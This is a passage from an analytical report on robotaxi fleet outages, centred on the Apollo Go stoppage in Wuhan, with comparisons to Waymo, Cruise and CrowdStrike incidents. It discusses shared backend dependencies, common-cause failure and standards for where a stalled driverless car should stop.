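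A shared defect can therefore cause only isolated incidents for weeks, then a cluster of them when several cars meet the same conditions. The faults suspected in Wuhan, by contrast, did not depend on a particular road layout. A lost connection or corrupted data could affect cars on a bridge, a ramp and a ring road at once.

The response to the freeway incidents did affect the whole fleet together. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then removed freeway trips nationwide. This was a precaution rather than a common-mode failure, because people chose to withdraw the function.

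### Shared congestion, then empty batteries

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock in San Francisco after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, places the cars near the Presidio and Crissy Field, two areas by the bridge, in its entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations.

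As in Wuhan, dozens of robotaxis were stuck in one city on one evening, but a car in a traffic jam has not necessarily failed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes failure, which leaves a component needing repair or replacement, from functional unavailability, in which the component could work but lacks something from outside. The waiting cars lacked a clear road, as did the human drivers around them. One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

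The cars that ran out of power did fail in the ordinary sense, because they could not have driven away even on an empty road. The common cause was congestion, and the common mode was an empty battery. These failures were probably spread over the evening, since cars with less charge would have run out sooner. Rausand and Lundteigen recognise a slow form of common-cause failure, in which units fail over a period of increased stress instead of all at once.

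There may also have been a cascade. A dead car blocks the vehicles behind it, and if some of those were Waymo cars low on charge, the delay could have brought them closer to running out too. The reports do not include the cars' positions or the order in which they ran out, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The crowd leaving the fireworks is enough to explain the initial jam.

Failures that occur close together are common-cause failures only if they share a cause. During the same celebrations that weekend, a Waymo car caught fire after it drove over a lit firework. The fire was unrelated to congestion or low charge, so an analyst should not count it with the strandings.

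### Classifying the Wuhan outage

Coincidence cannot explain the Wuhan stops, even under assumptions that strongly favor it. Suppose that 1,000 cars were on the road, that each stopped independently as often as once every 100 hours, and that the stops were spread over two hours. The average would be 20 stops, and the probability of 100 or more would be below 10⁻³⁶. The stops therefore had a shared cause, and this conclusion does not rely on the police notice or on anything Baidu told its passengers.

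The outage also meets the main conditions on Smith and Watson's list. Many cars could not perform their task, they stopped within a short period, and the effect was serious enough to disrupt the service and block major roads. Another condition is a single underlying defect or physical phenomenon. The outage very likely had one, but the records that would prove it remain private.

A cascade between cars is unlikely to explain more than a few of the stops. A stopped Apollo Go car could have blocked another behind it, particularly on an elevated road with no way off, but not cars many kilometres away across the Yangtze. The evidence also does not suggest that other traffic on those roads had stopped before the robotaxis did, as it had in San Francisco.

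"Common-mode" is also a fair description, because the cars all ended up stationary in the road. Some halted suddenly and others faltered first, so an engineer studying their software might treat these as several modes. But traffic police and passengers are concerned with the stop itself, and by that standard the mode was the same.

The classification depends partly on the cause, which is unknown. If bad data or a faulty release disrupted the cars' own software, the cars failed from a shared cause, and every definition covers the case. If a backend service or a link to it failed, the cars may have been working but lacked the support they needed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission would call them functionally unavailable. It would also treat the event as a dependence on another component, which analysts should model explicitly, and would reserve the term "common-cause" for shared causes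 not already in the model.

Rausand and Lundteigen, by contrast, count power cuts and failures of shared equipment among the specific causes of common-cause failures, and a failed backend fits that description well. This approach is more useful for a robotaxi fleet because the units of interest are the cars, which share the backend. A cascade could still have happened inside the backend, for instance if one server failed and overloaded the next, but the result for the cars would still have been a common-mode failure.

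Public information is not enough to calculate the beta factor for Apollo Go's cars, because Baidu does not publish how often they stop individually. Even with that figure, one mass stoppage would be weak evidence of how often to expect another. When an event has occurred once in a given period, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number in a period of that length runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

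"Fleet-wide" is probably the wrong word for the outage. The stopped cars were at most about a fifth of Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet, and all the reported stops were in that city. The term would be accurate for Wuhan only if nearly every car on the road that evening stopped, which is possible if no more than about 100 were in service. "Fleet-wide" does fit the suspension of service that followed.

The number of cars that stopped is also a minimum for the number exposed to the fault. If every car was exposed and each had some chance of stopping, as in a nonlethal shock, the same fault on a busier evening would probably have stopped more of them. If the fault disabled only a group of cars that shared a server or a software version, it could not have stopped more cars than that group contained. Until Baidu shows which of these happened, "city-wide" is the safer description, because it describes where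 cars stopped without implying that all of them did.

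## The central systems that robotaxis share

The number of cars a single fault can stop depends on what the cars share. Robotaxis have some things in common on board, such as identical software, and others outside the car: a mobile network, dispatch and routing services, maps, monitoring, remote assistance, a software update service, and the logins and certificates that let a car connect to the other services.

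Losing any of these systems should seldom affect steering or braking, because the computers on board interpret the sensors and control the car. They have to, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, too far to travel while waiting for a distant computer. In principle, a robotaxi that has lost contact with its operator can keep driving for some time, depending on what it has stored and what the operator allows.

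Baidu's descriptions concentrate on the equipment in the car. *Reimagining Mobility*, an undated set of slides by Helen Pan, who manages Baidu's American self-driving business, lists more than 40 sensors on the RT6 and calls its system "fully redundant". It also mentions six layers of "minimal risk conditions", the stable stopped states that a car is meant to reach when it cannot continue, but does not describe the layers. Spare sensors and controls protect a car when one of its own parts fails, but they cannot replace a server that the whole fleet uses.

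Baidu was less confident about its central computers. Its *Form 20-F*, the annual report it filed on 17 March 2026, two weeks before the outage, warned investors that some of its systems were "not fully redundant" and that its disaster planning did not cover every scenario. This warning is weak evidence about Apollo Go because it applies to the whole company, including its search engine, and large internet companies often publish similar ones. The filing describes Apollo Go's permits, cities and car models, but not how the cars connect to the backend, whether different cars use different servers, or how new software reaches the fleet.

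### The mobile network

A car that loses its mobile connection loses every other outside service at the same time. Short gaps are normal because cars drive through tunnels and areas with weak coverage. After a longer gap, the operator's rules determine whether the car continues.

General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise, told the American road-safety regulator that their planned car, the Origin, would keep driving without a connection up to a certain threshold, unless it needed help from staff. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) quoted this statement in a letter to the regulator, with the threshold blacked out. Baidu has not published a threshold for Apollo Go either.

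An offline driving mode of this kind is the most direct protection against a short outage. While a car is offline, however, staff cannot see it, speak to its passengers or call it back, and it could drive towards a road the police closed a minute earlier. The mode also helps only if the outage is shorter than the time limit for driving offline. If 1,000 cars lose contact together and each may drive alone for ten minutes, all the cars still on the road will reach the limit at the same moment. The operator can reduce that number by having cars use the ten minutes to finish their trips and park.

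Operators can also make a lost connection less likely by using several carriers. The Origin was to have SIM cards from all three major American networks. The extra equipment and data contracts add to the cost of each car, and the networks may not be fully independent, since carriers can share masts or rely on the same local power supply. Data from all the carriers may also pass through a single gateway on its way to the operator.

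San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 affected both the cars and their connection. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. According to Tech Brew, the mobile network was also down while Waymo's cars were sending staff requests for confirmation. A second SIM card would have helped only where the second carrier still had power.

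Crowds can overload a network even when nothing has broken. On 11 August 2023, ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district of San Francisco. Cruise first blamed limited bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away. In KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), it later said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for advice from staff, and that other Cruise cars queued behind it. The jam lasted about 15 minutes. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had delayed advice to several cars that weekend, and that its field staff had to move some cars near the festival.

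If the second explanation is correct, the North Beach jam was mainly a small cascade. The city was not convinced, because cars had stopped on more than one street and it was not obvious how a single pedestrian could have caused both queues. The city also suggested that a music festival might have kept the connection features described to the regulator from working. That criticism is weaker, because General Motors and Cruise had described the Origin's SIM cards, and the cars in North Beach were an earlier model. The episode is evidence that crowds can slow remote assistance, but it is weaker evidence that using several carriers does not work.

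### Dispatch, monitoring and remote assistance

The dispatch service matches passengers with cars. A car already carrying a passenger has its destination, so a dispatch failure alone should not stop it mid-ride. Cars would instead become idle one by one as their trips ended, over perhaps half an hour, and each would need somewhere to wait.

A car can also manage fairly easily without the routing service for a while, because it can work out its own route from an onboard map, although it will not learn of new traffic jams or closures. A routing service that keeps running but gives bad directions is more dangerous, because it could send many cars into the same blocked street. An operator can limit this risk by having each car check a proposed route against its own map and sensors. The check needs extra onboard computing, and it will sometimes reject a correct route because the stored map is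 out of date.

A car can drive while nobody monitors it, but the law may not permit this for long. In California, the operator of a driverless car must certify that a two-way link connects the car and its passengers to an employee who oversees the car remotely, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). An operator that let cars keep driving for hours without that link could be breaking the conditions of its permit, even if the cars drove perfectly.

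Remote assistance matters only when a car meets something its software cannot resolve. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every ten hours on average. If the assistance service failed, one or two cars would be waiting after a minute, and about 49 after half an hour. The stops would accumulate gradually unless something like a power cut made many cars need help at once.

An operator can reduce this dependence by letting the software make more decisions on its own. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo issued an update to help its cars deal more decisively with dead traffic lights, The Next Web reported. But employees then confirm fewer decisions, so they have less chance to catch a mistake before the car acts on it.

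These services can also fail together. On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. According to internal documents that WIRED saw, the cars sat stopped in the street while staff could not see where they were or speak to the passengers. Remote operators also lost the system they used to steer stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said that fallback systems had enabled the cars to move over, which is hard to reconcile with the documents.

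In a second outage, on 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped across San Francisco over 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages that WIRED also saw. As many as 20 of them caused a jam downtown. The 13 cars mentioned in the city's letter were a single group on Gough Street, a major one-way road, where clearing the cars by hand took hours. This outage is the closest well-documented precedent for the lost connection that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan.

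General Motors and Cruise later told the regulator that they had made technical and operational improvements and had seen no cluster of similar scale since June 2022. The improvements may well have prevented another 60-car outage, but San Francisco's records show that smaller clusters continued. The text of the city's letter refers to 21 other occasions since September 2022 when more than one Cruise car obstructed a street, although the entries in its table add up to 28. Seventeen of these involved only two cars, but two incidents in May 2023 involved eight or more. The table does not give causes, so some of the clusters may have had nothing to do with servers.

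The May outage also suggests that an operator could keep a second channel, with its own servers and login, for locating cars, talking to passengers and moving stopped vehicles. With this channel, which the SIM cards would not provide, staff could still clear the road when the main backend failed. But the operator would have to maintain and regularly test equipment it hardly ever used, and protect another route by which a hacker might reach the cars.

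### Maps, releases and certificates

A car can use maps stored on board for as long as they match the road. That could be weeks on an unchanged expressway, or less than a day near construction work. Software lasts longer, because a car that receives no new release keeps running the old one. Storing both on board protects the fleet well against the loss of the service that delivers updates, but leaves cars with some outdated information and without some corrections.

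The greater danger comes when the delivery service works and distributes a faulty file. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review*, 2024). The update was a routine change of settings, intended to gather information about possible new methods of attack, but it made Windows crash and disabled millions of devices worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024).

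The fault was a mismatch between CrowdStrike's checking program, which worked with 21 inputs, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. When that software tried to read the twenty-first, it went past the end of the list in memory, and the error crashed the whole operating system.

CrowdStrike had tested the type of update in March and released several earlier files of the same type without trouble, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Its checking program should have rejected the July file, but a bug let it through. The company then relied on the March tests instead of trying the new file on a small number of machines first.

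CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had were crashing each time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

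Afterwards CrowdStrike added automated tests for all its existing types of update. It also added further stages and acceptance checks to the release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The tests should catch more faulty files, and the stages limit how many machines receive a faulty file that the tests miss.

A robotaxi operator can stage its releases in the same way. It might send a new map to ten cars, wait a few hours, then send it to a hundred, and continue only if the cars behave normally. As a second safeguard, a car that detects a problem can automatically roll back to the previous version. The car must have that version on board and be able to restore it without contacting the backend. Otherwise, like the crashed Windows computers, it could be unable to fetch the file that would repair it. Rolling back while driving is also risky,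 so the car would normally have to stop first.

Staging delays corrections, including those that concern safety. If an operator updates one of ten groups each day, the last group waits nine days. Staging also works poorly against rare defects. Waymo's eight incidents with closed freeway lanes, for example, were spread over 37 days. If Waymo had first tried the same software on a tenth of its fleet, it would have expected 0.8 incidents in that time, with about a 45 per cent chance of seeing none and so missing the defect.

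Another way to limit the damage from a faulty file is to run different software on different machines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explained that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file that crashed Windows and were unaffected. Writing two complete driving systems for one robotaxi fleet would be very expensive. A cheaper option is to keep some cars on the previous version for a few weeks, which limits the damage from a new defect but leaves those cars with the old defects.

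Logins and certificates are easy to overlook because they play no direct part in driving. A certificate is a digital file that a car and a server use to prove their identities to each other, and it expires on a set date. A login may last only hours before the car has to renew it. While both remain valid, a car can stay connected even if the service that issues them is down. After they expire, the server will refuse the car even if the network and server are working.

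If an operator issues certificates to all its cars on the same day, the certificates can also expire on the same day. A faulty certificate on a shared server would lock the cars out together even if their own certificates were valid. Operators can stagger expiry dates, renew certificates well in advance and allow a grace period. These measures take more administration, and a long grace period gives a thief more time to use a stolen certificate. Baidu has not said how Apollo Go handles certificates or whether it stages its releases.

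### A thousand cars in ten groups

An operator can also divide the backend, so that each part of the fleet has its own servers and database. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis in ten groups of 100. If one group's servers fail, at most 100 cars stop. But a faulty release that the operator sends to all ten groups at once can still stop all 1,000, because every car installs the same file.

| Fault | Most cars it could stop |
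|---|---|
| The servers of one group fail | 100 |
| The operator tries a faulty release on one group and halts it there | 100 |
| One of two carriers fails, and half the cars can use only that carrier | 500 |
| The operator sends a faulty release to all ten groups at once | 1,000 |
| A login service that all ten groups use fails | 1,000 |

Dividing the backend makes each failure smaller but does not reduce the average number of stopped cars. Suppose each set of servers fails once in ten years and stops every car that depends on it. A single set serving 1,000 cars would stop all of them once a decade. Ten independent sets serving 100 cars each would produce about one failure a year, stopping 100 cars each time. Both arrangements average 100 stopped cars a year, but a city can cope with ten stoppages of 100 cars more easily than with one of 1,000.

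The sets of servers are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same engineers usually maintain them and install the same software on them. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects every set, a 1,000-car stoppage will happen about once in 100 years. That is ten times rarer than with a single backend, but creating 100 groups instead of ten would not make it any rarer. To reduce the risk further, the operator would have to address the shared causes, for example by staging its backend releases too.

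Separate groups also need more computing capacity. Suppose the fleet sends requests independently, with an average of 100 in progress at any moment, and the operator provides capacity for three standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation for such requests is the square root of the average, so one shared pool would need capacity for 130 requests. Ten separate groups, each averaging ten requests, would need capacity for about 19.5 each, or 195 in total. The divided backend would need 50% more capacity because a busy group could not use a quiet group's spare capacity.

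The operator must also decide how to group the cars. Grouping them by district is convenient for maps and local staff, but a failure would leave up to 100 stopped cars in one part of the city. If each group contained cars from every district, the stopped cars would be spread across the city and block individual roads less severely, although tow crews would have to travel further.

The partial stoppage in Wuhan might suggest that Apollo Go divides its backend, but Baidu has not disclosed whether it does. Baidu's annual report describes an in-house platform that allocates computing resources and moves services automatically, which helps its search engine run across several data centres. The report does not connect this platform with Apollo Go. Even if the cars do use it, moving a service to healthy machines helps when a server breaks, but a faulty program will usually fail on the new machines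 too.

### Faults in a fleet of 96 robots

Robotaxi operators rarely publish enough detail to show how faults spread through a fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides that detail for 96 robots that practised tasks such as packing phones and assembling stools. Cloud servers calculated the robots' movements a short sequence at a time, so the robots depended on the network much more than a self-driving car does.

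During a training run of nearly seven hours, not counting a lunch break, 22 of the robots had 30 faults between them. Nineteen of the faults began with a computing or network problem, such as a computer running out of memory. These faults affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. Nine faults in the robots' own hardware affected only six robots and lasted a median of eight minutes, although one lasted 72. The other two faults involved robots that were not ready to start.

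The researchers grouped faults that began within two minutes of each other, which reduced the 30 faults to 19 events. At least 12 faults, or 40 per cent, therefore began close to another one. In one cluster, four robots with consecutive numbers stopped within two minutes because of exhausted memory, and none returned that day. A few clusters may have been coincidences, and one day is a small sample. Even so, 40 per cent is well above 10 per cent, the highest beta factor in the IEC 61508 checklist. Values from industrial safety equipment may be much too low for machines that depend on shared computers.

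The control software limited the damage by restarting only the failed robot's program and reconnecting it, while the other robots carried on. The fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its operating time to all the faults combined. For 14 events, the researchers compared the number of tasks the fleet attempted in the ten minutes before and after each one. At the median, the fleet attempted 99 per cent as many tasks afterwards as before, and in the worst case 88 per cent.

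The researchers then estimated what would have happened if every event had forced them to restart the whole system. The fleet would have completed 92 per cent as many attempts as it did with a two-minute restart, and 74 per cent with a ten-minute restart. These simulations, based on the day's records, leave out the time needed to repair the failed robot, so the real losses could have been greater. The researchers' model also predicts that restarting everything causes greater losses as a fleet grows, because a larger fleet has more faults and each restart interrupts more robots.

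A robotaxi operator could use the same approach by reconnecting one car, or restarting one group's servers, without interrupting the rest of the fleet. This works only if the fault is local. The robots shared a pool of cloud computing, which let active robots use capacity that paused ones did not need, and all 96 reached it through a single data link. The link did not fail during the run, but if it had, every robot would have stopped, and restarting them one at a time would not have helped.

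## Stopping in the lane as a safety response

A robotaxi that cannot continue without one of these shared systems should stop in a minimal risk condition. This is usually defined as in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016: a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car at Level 4 of J3016's automation scale must be able to reach this condition without human help.

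Under J3016, the car may stop within its current path, leave the active lanes before stopping, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where the car is. In one of its examples, a Level 4 car moves out of the active lanes of a freeway before stopping. This is only an illustration, because J3016 describes the technology and imposes no requirements, so a robotaxi that stops in the fast lane can still meet the definition.

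### Four ways to stop

A car can brake immediately, slow down and stop in its lane, pull over to the roadside, or leave the road at the next exit. Each option takes the car further from traffic than the one before, but requires more of its equipment to be working. The table is a rough guide because the details depend on the car's design.

| Way of stopping | What the car needs | If it loses only its connection | If it loses its side and rear sensors | If it loses its main computer |
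|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake immediately | Brakes and a simple controller | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Slow down and stop in lane | Also steering, and forward sensors that can follow the lane | Possible | Possible | Possible with a backup computer |
| Pull over | Also a view of traffic beside and behind, and a place to stop | Possible | Risky, unless the car is already beside the shoulder | Possible if the backup can change lanes |
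| Leave at the next exit | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving, and a stored map | Possible | Risky, unless the car is already in the exit lane | Unlikely |

A lost connection does not rule out any of the four, provided the car stores its map on board. Damaged sensors or computers limit the car more. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in Connected Automated Driving's European glossary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might stop immediately.

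If a fault disables the driving system completely, the car cannot perform any of these manoeuvres under its own control, but a separate function in the vehicle can bring it to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a minimal risk condition achieved by the driving system.

### The case for stopping, on an elevated road at night

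The industry source in The Paper, who suspected a safety self-check, regarded the Wuhan stop as intended protection. According to FintecDaily's account of the argument, local rules in San Francisco require a "minimal risk strategy" at Level 4, like the one that halted Waymo's cars. Even if they do, a duty to reach a minimal risk condition does not oblige a car to stop in a traffic lane. The source makes a more persuasive broader point, that a car which stops because it has detected a problem may be working as designed.

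Whether they were right to design it that way is a separate question. The argument for stopping in the lane has three premises:

1. The car cannot confirm that it is still driving safely.
2. A moving car carries more energy than a stationary one, so it can do more harm.
3. Drivers behind can see a stationary car and avoid it.

All three are reasonable on a quiet city street, where traffic is slow and there is usually room to pass, but they are much harder to justify on an elevated expressway at night.

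Whether a car can confirm that it is driving safely depends on the fault. A car without working forward sensors cannot, and driving another kilometre could kill someone. If only the connection is lost, the car can still detect the road and check its own computers. Bad data is more troubling than a lost connection because the car may be unable to identify which information is wrong.

The point about energy is correct for a car that might hit a pedestrian or a wall, but on an expressway the main danger is a collision with other traffic, and its severity depends on the difference in speed. If a driver at 80 km/h hits a stationary robotaxi without braking, the difference is 80 km/h. If the robotaxi is still moving at 60 km/h, the difference is only 20 km/h. For two cars of equal weight, the energy that crushes them rises with the square of this difference, so it is 16 times as great when the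 robotaxi is stationary.

Drivers can usually avoid a stationary car if they see it early enough. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 86 metres to stop. Hazard lights are visible from much further away, but drivers need time to realise that the car is not moving. If a van in front swerves at the last moment and reveals the robotaxi 40 metres ahead, the driver has only 1.8 seconds before reaching it. The rear-end collisions in Wuhan are evidence that some drivers did not stop or steer away in time.

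Braking gently helps a little by giving the drivers immediately behind more time, but it doesn't help drivers who reach the stopped car ten minutes later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h stops in under six seconds and about 62 metres.

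The choice between stopping and driving on therefore depends on how long the car will wait. Suppose the car can reach the next exit, two kilometres away, in two minutes at 60 km/h, and a crew would take an hour to remove it if it stopped in the lane. Driving on is then safer unless a minute of impaired driving is more than 30 times as dangerous as a minute of standing in traffic. If the crew needed only ten minutes, the threshold would fall to five times. The ratio may exceed 30 for a car with a damaged forward sensor, but it is probably far lower for a car that has lost only its connection.

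Wang reported that Zhu Xichan, who suspected a communication breakdown, thought the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes. This fits Zhu's view of the cause, since cars that had lost their connection but still had sound driving software would have had what they needed to pull over. If bad data had disrupted the software, pulling over would have been riskier and Zhu's recommendation harder to defend.

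A car also needs somewhere to pull over. Some elevated roads have no hard shoulder, and on roads that do, a car in the fast lane may have to cross two lanes of traffic to reach it. In those cases, the better choice is often to continue slowly to an exit with the hazard lights on.

### A hundred cars at once

When a shared fault stops many cars, each one is also likely to wait longer for a crew. Suppose a crew clears a single stopped car in ten minutes, but a hundred cars stopped together wait an hour each. The hundred cars stand in traffic for a total of 100 hours, so their combined exposure to rear-end collisions is 600 times that of the single car, even though there are only 100 times as many cars.

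The disruption from stopped cars can also grow faster than their number. Suppose a three-lane expressway carries 4,500 vehicles an hour, and each lane can carry at most 2,000. One stopped robotaxi leaves room for 4,000, so the queue behind it grows by 500 vehicles an hour. If a second robotaxi stops beside it, only one lane remains and the queue grows by 2,500 an hour, five times as fast. After an hour the queue would be about six kilometres long, with a new risk of collisions where fast traffic reaches its tail. Tow trucks would have to get through the same queue. A second robotaxi stopped in the same lane as the first would add much less disruption.

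Robotaxis can also block one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed this in pictures of the San Francisco power cut, and pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others. That is difficult for an operator whose system treats each car independently. A car at the back may be ready to drive but have no room because the one at the front is waiting for help.

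In its closing commentary, FintecDaily similarly criticizes the argument that the stops were an intended protection, saying that the collective standstill itself harmed public order. A rule that protects one car's passengers by stopping the car can therefore be a poor rule for a fleet, even if every car follows it correctly.

Shared faults are also the best argument for stopping in the lane. If a hundred cars have received the same corrupted map, they could all misjudge a lane change or an exit in the same way. Braking in the lane relies on fewer shared components, so it is less likely to fail across the fleet. Pulling over can also leave a row of robotaxis on the hard shoulder, obstructing ambulances and police cars that need it to get past a queue.

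A designer could address this by giving different faults different responses. A lost connection is easy to recognise because messages from the backend stop arriving, and the car could respond by driving to the next exit and parking. If a self-check found that the car's sensor data did not match its stored map, the car could stop sooner. Separate responses would need more testing than a single rule, and an incorrect diagnosis could still send a faulty car into traffic.

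The car cannot detect how many others have stopped, particularly if it has lost contact with the backend. Its designers therefore have to choose a response that is tolerable even when every car in the fleet does the same thing. For a lost connection, this suggests that the car should pull off the road.

### Smith's minimum standard

J3016 gives manufacturers little reason to make this effort, since a stop in the lane may already satisfy its definition. Smith had proposed a stricter one in an essay that Stanford CIS (2022) published. It separates two ideas that J3016 combines:

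- The **attainable** minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The **expected** minimal risk condition is the state it should reach, given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings only.

The expected condition would require the car, at a minimum, to stop outside the active lanes unless its mechanical parts or the surroundings prevented it. A weakness in the driving system would not excuse a stop in the lane.

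Smith illustrates the difference with three cases. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in the lane even though it can still move and the shoulder is clear. Stopping there is the best attainable outcome, but it falls short of the expected one. Smith would call that a failure of the driving system, though possibly an acceptable one, since no system is perfect.

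The main argument for the floor is about the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system drives the car in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over. If that person does not respond, the car may stop in its lane, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy. At Level 4, the same stop can count as a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that if a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, any system that reliably stops will qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 will disappear.

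SAE International's J3016 partly answers Smith's objection. It states that a system that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself in some of the circumstances that demand it, but not all, is not Level 4. This would exclude a car that can stop safely only where there is a shoulder. The objection still stands, however, because a system that counts every stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition would meet the test everywhere.

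One difficulty with the floor, as Smith admits, is that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the car. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, could belong to either. The backend raises a similar problem because a public mobile network might count as part of the surroundings. It seems fairly clear that it should not, since a lost signal does not physically block the way to the shoulder. The floor also doesn't specify how far a car must drive to avoid stopping in the lane. On an elevated road without a shoulder, one engineer could conclude that the surroundings excuse a stop in the lane, and another that the car should continue to an exit three kilometres away.

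After the San Francisco power cut, Smith applied the argument to cars that wait for remote assistance. Smith considers such a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition, but arguably Level 3 if it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Smith did not know which description fitted Waymo's cars, and so did not reclassify them.

The Wuhan cars' Level 4 status would depend on whether they stopped by design. J3016 assigns levels according to the role a system is meant to perform, so a malfunction does not turn a Level 4 car into a Level 3 one. But if Baidu designed its cars to wait in traffic whenever they lost contact with the backend, Smith's criticism applies directly. Defending the stop as intended would then weaken the case for calling the cars Level 4. The label matters in practice because nobody on board the Wuhan cars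 could have taken over.

Smith had also proposed ranking kinds of stop, from stopping in an active lane to stopping on a wide shoulder or in a parking lot. Industry groups have done some of this work. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) matched stopping behaviour to road and vehicle conditions, and AVSC (2025), an American industry consortium, published a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles. These give engineers more precise terms, but the terms alone do not require a car to leave the lane.

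### The rules in 2026

SAE International appears not to have revised J3016 in 2026, so the 2021 definition still permits a stop in the lane. The European rules are somewhat stricter and require a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking into account traffic and the road. But "possible" could refer to what the road allows or to what a damaged driving system can manage, the same ambiguity that Smith found in J3016. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several other definitions in March but not this one.

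Under the European rules, a car may move again once its own checks or an operator confirm that the problem has gone. A remote operator can also ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. This would help a car a few metres from a shoulder, but not one that had lost its connection to the operator.

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum made a larger change on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the main regulation, No. 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Its drafters had largely completed the text before the Wuhan outage, so the regulation was not a response to that failure.

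The UN rules replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", a change that Smith had called unfortunate before it was made. The new term implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, so it more accurately describes a car stopped in the fast lane.

The rules are no stricter than J3016 about where a car should stop. According to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, the rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The document's examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

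An April proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), came closer to Smith's minimum. It stated that a car leaving its permitted operating conditions must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. This requirement would cover a lost connection only if the manufacturer had made connectivity one of those conditions.

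The reporting rules also have a gap. Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location, as SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out. A hundred cars might therefore stop in traffic lanes without producing any reports under this heading, although any collisions could fall under another. The regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic, but it is unclear whether this applies to a car that has already stopped because of a fault.

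The drafters have left the question open. In July they removed a passage on the choice of stopping place from their guidance on failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the working papers. They agreed to consider later what should happen when that choice may have contributed to a collision. In October, Canada proposed that the driving system must select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one, but kept "stopped in lane" among the examples. The United Kingdom raised the possibility of new requirements for cars that do not receive the remote support they expect, which would address a lost connection more directly. The working group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to submit its proposals.

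## Why help was slow when many cars called at once

When a robotaxi stops and cannot continue, someone at the company has to answer the passengers' call, and if the car will not restart, someone has to come and move it. On 31 March, some Apollo Go passengers got an answer in seconds, while others waited up to two hours for anyone to arrive.

### What passengers found when they asked for help

The passenger Red Star News interviewed got the quickest response. After waiting ten minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the screen, the passenger pressed the SOS button. FintecDaily reports that an agent answered in well under half a minute and offered a refund.

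Lu Guanggu had far more trouble getting help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes Lu's video, in which the system disconnected repeated calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. Lu eventually got through on an ordinary hotline, was told that a specialist would come, and called the police after waiting almost an hour. Traffic officers arrived at about 23:00 with an Apollo Go driver and escorted Lu off the elevated road.

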